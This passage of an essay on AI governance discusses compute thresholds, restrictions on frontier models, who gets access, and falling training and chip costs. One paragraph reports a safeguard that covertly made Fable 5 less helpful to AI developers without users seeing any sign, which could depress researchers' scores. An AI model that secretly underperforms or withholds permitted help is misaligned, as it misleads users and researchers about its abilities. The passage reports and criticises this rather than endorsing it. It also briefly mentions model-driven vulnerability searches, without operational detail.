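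*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls inference scaling a big challenge for compute thresholds, but adds that a model of GPT-4's ability might not make good use of most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times as much. Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward, because whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how each customer used the model.

Developers and regulators also disagree about which compute to count. The EU Act's explanatory text includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute. That was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now that labs do so much reinforcement learning. Even with a perfect definition, regulators would still rely on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI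 Compute* (2026) found no independent technical system for verifying the reported figures or detecting undeclared training runs.

The state laws may already miss important models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. The threshold does not work as a first filter for such models, which makes the EU's power to designate a model by its abilities more useful.

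### Checking what outsiders can't repeat

Science depends on people checking each other's results, and concentrating restraint on frontier models makes the most important AI results the hardest to check. How serious this is depends on the claim. Anyone with a computer can test Anthropic's published attack on HAWK, although finding it cost about $100,000. Testing a claim about how a finished model behaves requires access to that model. Testing a claim about its training, such as that a data filter removed a dangerous ability, may require a second training run that no university can afford.

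Paid access doesn't always let researchers study a model properly. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Fable 5's system card on a safeguard that made the model less helpful to people developing frontier language models. Users would see no sign of this. Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up AI development, and that the safeguard avoided helping the developers most willing to break the company's terms. But a scientist measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have recorded a falsely low score. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reports that Anthropic was reversing the policy two days after launch.

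Researcher access programmes are one reply to this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic both give free credit to selected outside researchers, and OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 per applicant. At Mythos Preview's price, $1,000 would buy 8 million output tokens. That is enough for a small study, but $1,000 is only 1% of what the HAWK search cost. The companies also choose who takes part, so these programmes are better suited to ordinary research than to independent scrutiny.

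Specialist evaluators can do more, provided they get access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups for testing, including government organisations. But *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although similar US organisations could. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can lose access to the models that most need checking.

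A legal right of access would be firmer, and the EU now has one. However, its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, which is few for dozens of models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Some companies also want more outside evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive has called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

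Public computing lets scientists train their own models and publish everything about them. France provided the chips for BLOOM and Switzerland provided those for Apertus, and the US National Science Foundation has piloted a shared National AI Research Resource since 2024. These machines are still small by frontier standards. If the 4,096 chips available to Apertus were as fast as H100s, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take them more than two years.

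Scientists can learn a lot from much smaller training runs. O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on models that would cost about $50,000 each to train, and anyone with a modest grant could repeat their work. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some training methods make a large difference only at large scale, so small experiments can't settle everything. Public computing therefore works best alongside access to frontier models, so that researchers can check whether a finding from a small model still holds in them.

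### Who gets the restricted models

A company that restricts a model also decides who benefits from it. Most of Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview were already among the world's richest technology companies. Billions of people use their software, which is a good reason to choose them, but the choice also gave those companies an advantage that smaller competitors could not buy.

Governments can then take over the choice of who gets access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview by June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Some early users, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, both American, kept the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access for a few weeks.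 The order was temporary, and the 1 July release date that a Moonshot employee gave for Fable 5 probably refers to that model's return.

Bernardi and colleagues list a wider distribution of power, less market concentration and easier outside scrutiny among the benefits of open weights. They also note real harms from open models, such as sexual deepfakes of people who never consented. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets outsiders see what labs are working on, which they need to know to hold the labs accountable.

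A lab can partly answer this objection by publishing information about a model without releasing it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has more than 240 pages of tests and analysis, and it reports failures that reflect badly on the company. Readers still have to trust most of the results, but they know what to ask for when they get access.

Supporters of restraint can also reply that the concentration doesn't last, because open-weight models have been only about three to ten months behind. But if a rival publishes an equivalent model after six months, the restriction stops protecting people from criminals then too, so supporters can't promise both long protection and a short monopoly for the company.

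### States that can afford to replicate

Universities and most criminals can't afford a frontier model, but the richest states can, and some of those could do more harm than any criminal group. In the invented example of a $200 million model, withholding delayed a hostile state by three months and everyone else by a year, which prevented $75 million of the year's $120 million of harm, or 63%. If the state did $50 million of harm a month instead of $5 million, withholding would prevent $210 million of $660 million, or 32%.

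The delay is worth more in dollars in the second case, so the existence of a powerful state is not a reason to publish. But the delay leaves most of the danger in place, and a government that relied on the model's training cost for protection would be badly prepared. A state may also avoid that cost by stealing the weights, so a lab worried about states has to spend heavily on security.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse a result, not just the most capable. States may be the hardest to hold back, but many other groups have less talent and computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that far more people can rebuild a model from a paper than could have had the original idea. Keeping the idea secret might therefore delay even a rich state, if it has few researchers at the frontier. China has many, so secrecy would delay it less. Secrecy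 would also mean withholding the method along with the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, which makes it harder for outside scientists to learn from the work or check it.

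## Whether falling costs remove the compute barrier

The case for restricting frontier models depends on the assumption that few people can afford to train one. If training keeps getting cheaper, a criminal group may later be able to reproduce a model that only a state or a large company could reproduce this year.

The cost of a training run is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Forecasts of this cost often merge three separate trends: the hourly rent of a chip, the work a chip does per dollar of rent, and the compute that a given capability requires. Work per dollar depends on the rent, the chip's speed, and how fully the software uses the chip. The compute requirement falls as methods and data improve, and in 2026 it kept falling while rents rose sharply.

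### How GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 he trained a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests, using eight H100s for 3.04 hours at a cost of about $73.

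The cost of training fell mainly because the number of chip-hours needed dropped from 5,376 to 24. The price of a chip-hour fell much less, from $8 to about $3. Faster chips account for some of the drop in chip-hours, and better methods, data and software account for the rest.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued, better hardware made GPT-2 about 11 times cheaper to train between 2019 and 2026. Other changes would account for the remaining factor of about 50 in the 600-fold drop in cost.

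An experiment at a similar scale gives nearly the same number. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a typical public model design and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. With a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

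The 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, which the Brown students built to replicate GPT-2. Anyone can now download a much better one, so a small group gets the largest part of this gain for free.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress in larger models

Karpathy's run used about $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP if his chips reached 35% utilisation. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is more than three million times as large, and progress at that scale may be faster or slower.

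Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate for larger models. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. So the team combined 38 tests of 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained these with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Given $k$, they could calculate $b$ for every other model, and among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$,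 or about six, each year.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three generations of Llama. The first two give rates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, a figure Ho and colleagues distrust and can't explain. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

They also assume that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise, since the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. That might be one reason Patel and Han's small models improved by only 1.9-fold a year. Another is that Ho's team tested finished models, which had also benefited from better training after pre-training.

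### Anthropic's account of its own models

In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities and says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

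His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of the models took far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a change it thinks would affect its own models more than most other companies'.

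If some frontier models took far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, many more companies may be able to afford the final training run than the price of about $220 million suggests. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, had already reported that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger.

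*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a secret project could use a smaller one. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had written "most", so its strongest models may have used more compute. He guessed that if Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and newer methods were three times as efficient, matching it would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP.

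Anthropic's figure also reflects what the company can do with its own methods. An outsider without them would need more compute and would have to pay for some of the exploration that produced them. Anthropic guards these methods. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

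A smaller training run doesn't always mean a cheaper model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI trained a better model with less compute by putting more effort into post-training, the stage after pre-training. But expanding post-training takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, which is slow to design and collect. Some of the cost therefore moved from the final run to experiments and curated data.

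Anthropic's models show how much this later stage can add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of finished models' abilities. An outsider who could repeat only the pre-training would not reproduce that improvement.

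### Why chip rents rose in 2026

From January to late October 2026, GPU rental-price indices rose by about 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Chips normally lose value as better ones appear, so an outsider willing to wait could expect to rent the same computing power for less each year, but in 2026 waiting made it more expensive. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports further price changes for 28 November.

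| Chip | Rent per hour, 28 November 2026 | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but much more memory, and it costs more than twice as much to rent. Memory matters most for running large models, because the chip has to hold the model's weights and a record of every conversation in progress. The gap in rents therefore suggests that companies are competing mainly for chips to run models, but it also affects the cost of training. A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $240 million on H100s at the late November price, and about $550 million if only H200s were available.

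NVIDIA's earnings call on 17 November also indicated that chip rents were rising. According to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report of the call, customers were renewing long leases on Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch.

Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief and interim chief executive, attributed this to the falling price of using AI models. The price per token had dropped nearly 60% since May, so people used far more tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier. Kress has an interest in describing demand as strong, and OpenRouter serves only part of the market. But lessors could not have doubled the rent on old chips unless customers were willing to pay it.

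Supply was also growing quickly, but demand grew faster. NVIDIA reported that its quarterly data-centre revenue had risen 110% in a year, to $107.6 billion. Kress pointed to land, electricity and buildings as constraints, since chips can't be used until a data centre can power them. Memory also accounts for more of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year orders for memory.

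A shortage also affects who can get chips. Kress said that NVIDIA charges all its customers the same price, but checks that they have the money and a building ready before it ships. If a customer has a weak credit rating, NVIDIA may also ask whether anyone has agreed to buy the computing power. These checks are ordinary business caution, but they would complicate things for a group building a large cluster in secret.

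Rents may well fall again. NVIDIA expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Even if rents don't fall, higher rents only slow the fall in training costs. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold in a year while rents rise 35%, the cost still falls 4.4-fold. If the compute needed falls only 1.9-fold, the improvement Patel and Han measured, the cost falls 1.4-fold.

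### How long until a small budget is enough

Suppose a result costs $R$ to replicate today, an outsider can spend $B$, and the cost falls by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years the cost is $R/g^t$. Setting this equal to $B$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(R/B)}{\ln g}$$

The table applies this to a model that costs $200 million to train. The first rate is Patel and Han's for small models, the second is GPT-2's fall in price, and the third is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The first and third rates don't include any change in the price of computing.

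| Outsider's budget | 1.9-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| $1 million | 8.3 years | 5.8 years | 3.0 years |
| $100,000 | 11.8 years | 8.3 years | 4.2 years |
| $5,000 | 16.5 years | 11.6 years | 5.9 years |

The rate at which training costs fall matters more than the starting price. If costs fall 2.5-fold a year, a model that costs twice as much to train takes only nine more months to come within the same budget. But the range that Ho and colleagues give for $g$ is so wide that a $200 million training cost could fall to $100,000 in two years or never.

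The GPT-2 rate may be too optimistic for a frontier model. Programmers have spent years speeding up small runs, partly as a hobby, and each attempt costs a few dollars. Nobody can try hundreds of versions of a $200 million run. A small model also fits on one server, whereas a large run needs a fast network and experienced engineers, whose pay doesn't fall at the same rate as the price of computation.

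Ho's sixfold rate describes the best models of each period, whose developers often keep their methods secret. Outsiders may have to rediscover those methods or wait for someone to publish them. The rate also covers only the final training run, and the cost of exploratory experiments could fall more slowly.

Progress could also be much faster than either rate, because AI now does part of the research. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models, measuring how badly each predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of this measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

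That isn't a sevenfold increase in efficiency, because a model can also predict text better when its developer spends more on training it. Radar Digital also reports that improvement in OpenAI's scores on tests of ability did not speed up nearly as much. Still, such a sharp change makes it risky to rely on a rate from 2019 or even 2025.

### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. In their example, an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which benefits the largest spenders too.

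In the formula from Ho and colleagues, both effects come from an increase in $b$. Compare a lab that spends $200 million on a training run with a group that spends $100,000. If they pay the same price for compute and know the same methods, the difference in their models' capability is

$$0.168 \times \ln(2{,}000) \approx 1.28$$

The small group starts 1.28 behind the lab, which is somewhat more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When $b$ rises by 0.297 a year, the group catches up with the lab's present model after about 4.3 years. But by then the lab's newest model has also improved by 1.28, so the group is as far behind as before. A capability can therefore spread to everyone while the leader keeps its entire advantage.

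The leaders are also spending more. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so training budgets may have grown at a different rate. If a lab quadrupled its training compute every year while the small group's budget stayed the same, the gap would widen by another 0.23 a year. Secret methods would widen it further, because the lab's $b$ would be higher than everyone else's.

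Pilz and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model hardly helps. Some kinds of misuse may have a ceiling too. Once a model can write a scam email that fools most people, a criminal gains little from a better model, and only the access effect matters.

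Where there is no such ceiling, dangerous abilities should usually appear first in the models of the largest spenders, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to concentrate oversight there. A lab can also use its better model for defence, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. This won't work everywhere, because even a very good model of proteins might not yield a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

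### What the open-weight gap measures

The simplest version of this model leaves out the option of downloading weights that someone else paid to train. Measurements from Epoch AI and AISI have put open-weight models roughly three to ten months behind the best closed ones, far less than the four to eight years it might take for the cost of a $200 million training run to fall to $100,000.

If costs fall sixfold a year, a developer that is three to ten months behind is as disadvantaged as one with the same methods but 1.6 to 4.5 times less compute. No small group is that close. The developers of the best open models are well-funded companies that hire skilled engineers and can distil stronger models. The three-to-ten-month gap therefore measures how soon such a company catches up and publishes a comparable model, and is a poor guide to how soon a criminal group could afford to train one itself.

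It suggests that the leaders have kept their advantage so far. The measurements differ too much to establish that the gap is growing, but the gap isn't clearly closing.

The same gap in months may also represent a bigger difference in ability than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

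Comparisons between released models also leave out the models that labs haven't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic's lead over open-weight developers was therefore longer than any test of public models could show, although outsiders couldn't use the unreleased models.

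A limited supply of chips may lengthen the gap further. EconoTimes reports that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November 2026 until 2027. Moonshot may take a year or longer between releases instead of six months. If so, chip restrictions could make other developers take longer to match the leaders' newest models, even as training methods improve.

### The cost of running a model

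Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it, but they still have to pay to run it. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so GPT-3, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, could generate about 900 billion with the same number of operations. Few individual users need that much text, so running a model costs most of them a tiny fraction of what training it would.

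The memory a model needs sets a minimum cost even for light use. GLM-5.3 needs three H100s, which together cost about $8.85 an hour at the late November price, or roughly $78,000 for a year of continuous use. A person with $5,000 could run it for a little over three weeks, and a criminal group with $300,000 could run nearly four copies all year.

Whether this stops anyone depends on how much work the misuse takes. Turning Firefox's published security fixes into attacks cost roughly $1,000 per release, which an individual can afford. The search that broke HAWK cost about $100,000 in model usage. Someone with free access to the weights of an equally good model might still be unable to pay for such a search, or for the many failed ones that could precede it.

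Developers can also spend less on training a model and more on running it by letting it reason for longer. This helps a group that needs a few very good answers, but it is much less useful for fraud that involves writing to millions of people.

The cost of running models is falling too, despite the higher rents. If the price per token kept dropping by 60% every six months, a $100,000 search would cost $5,000 in about 20 months. The average price can also fall when customers switch to cheaper models, so the price of using any particular model may have fallen less.

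There will be enough hardware for a small group. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open ones. But most people would have to rent that hardware, and a cloud company can refuse a customer or close an account even when the model's developer no longer has control.
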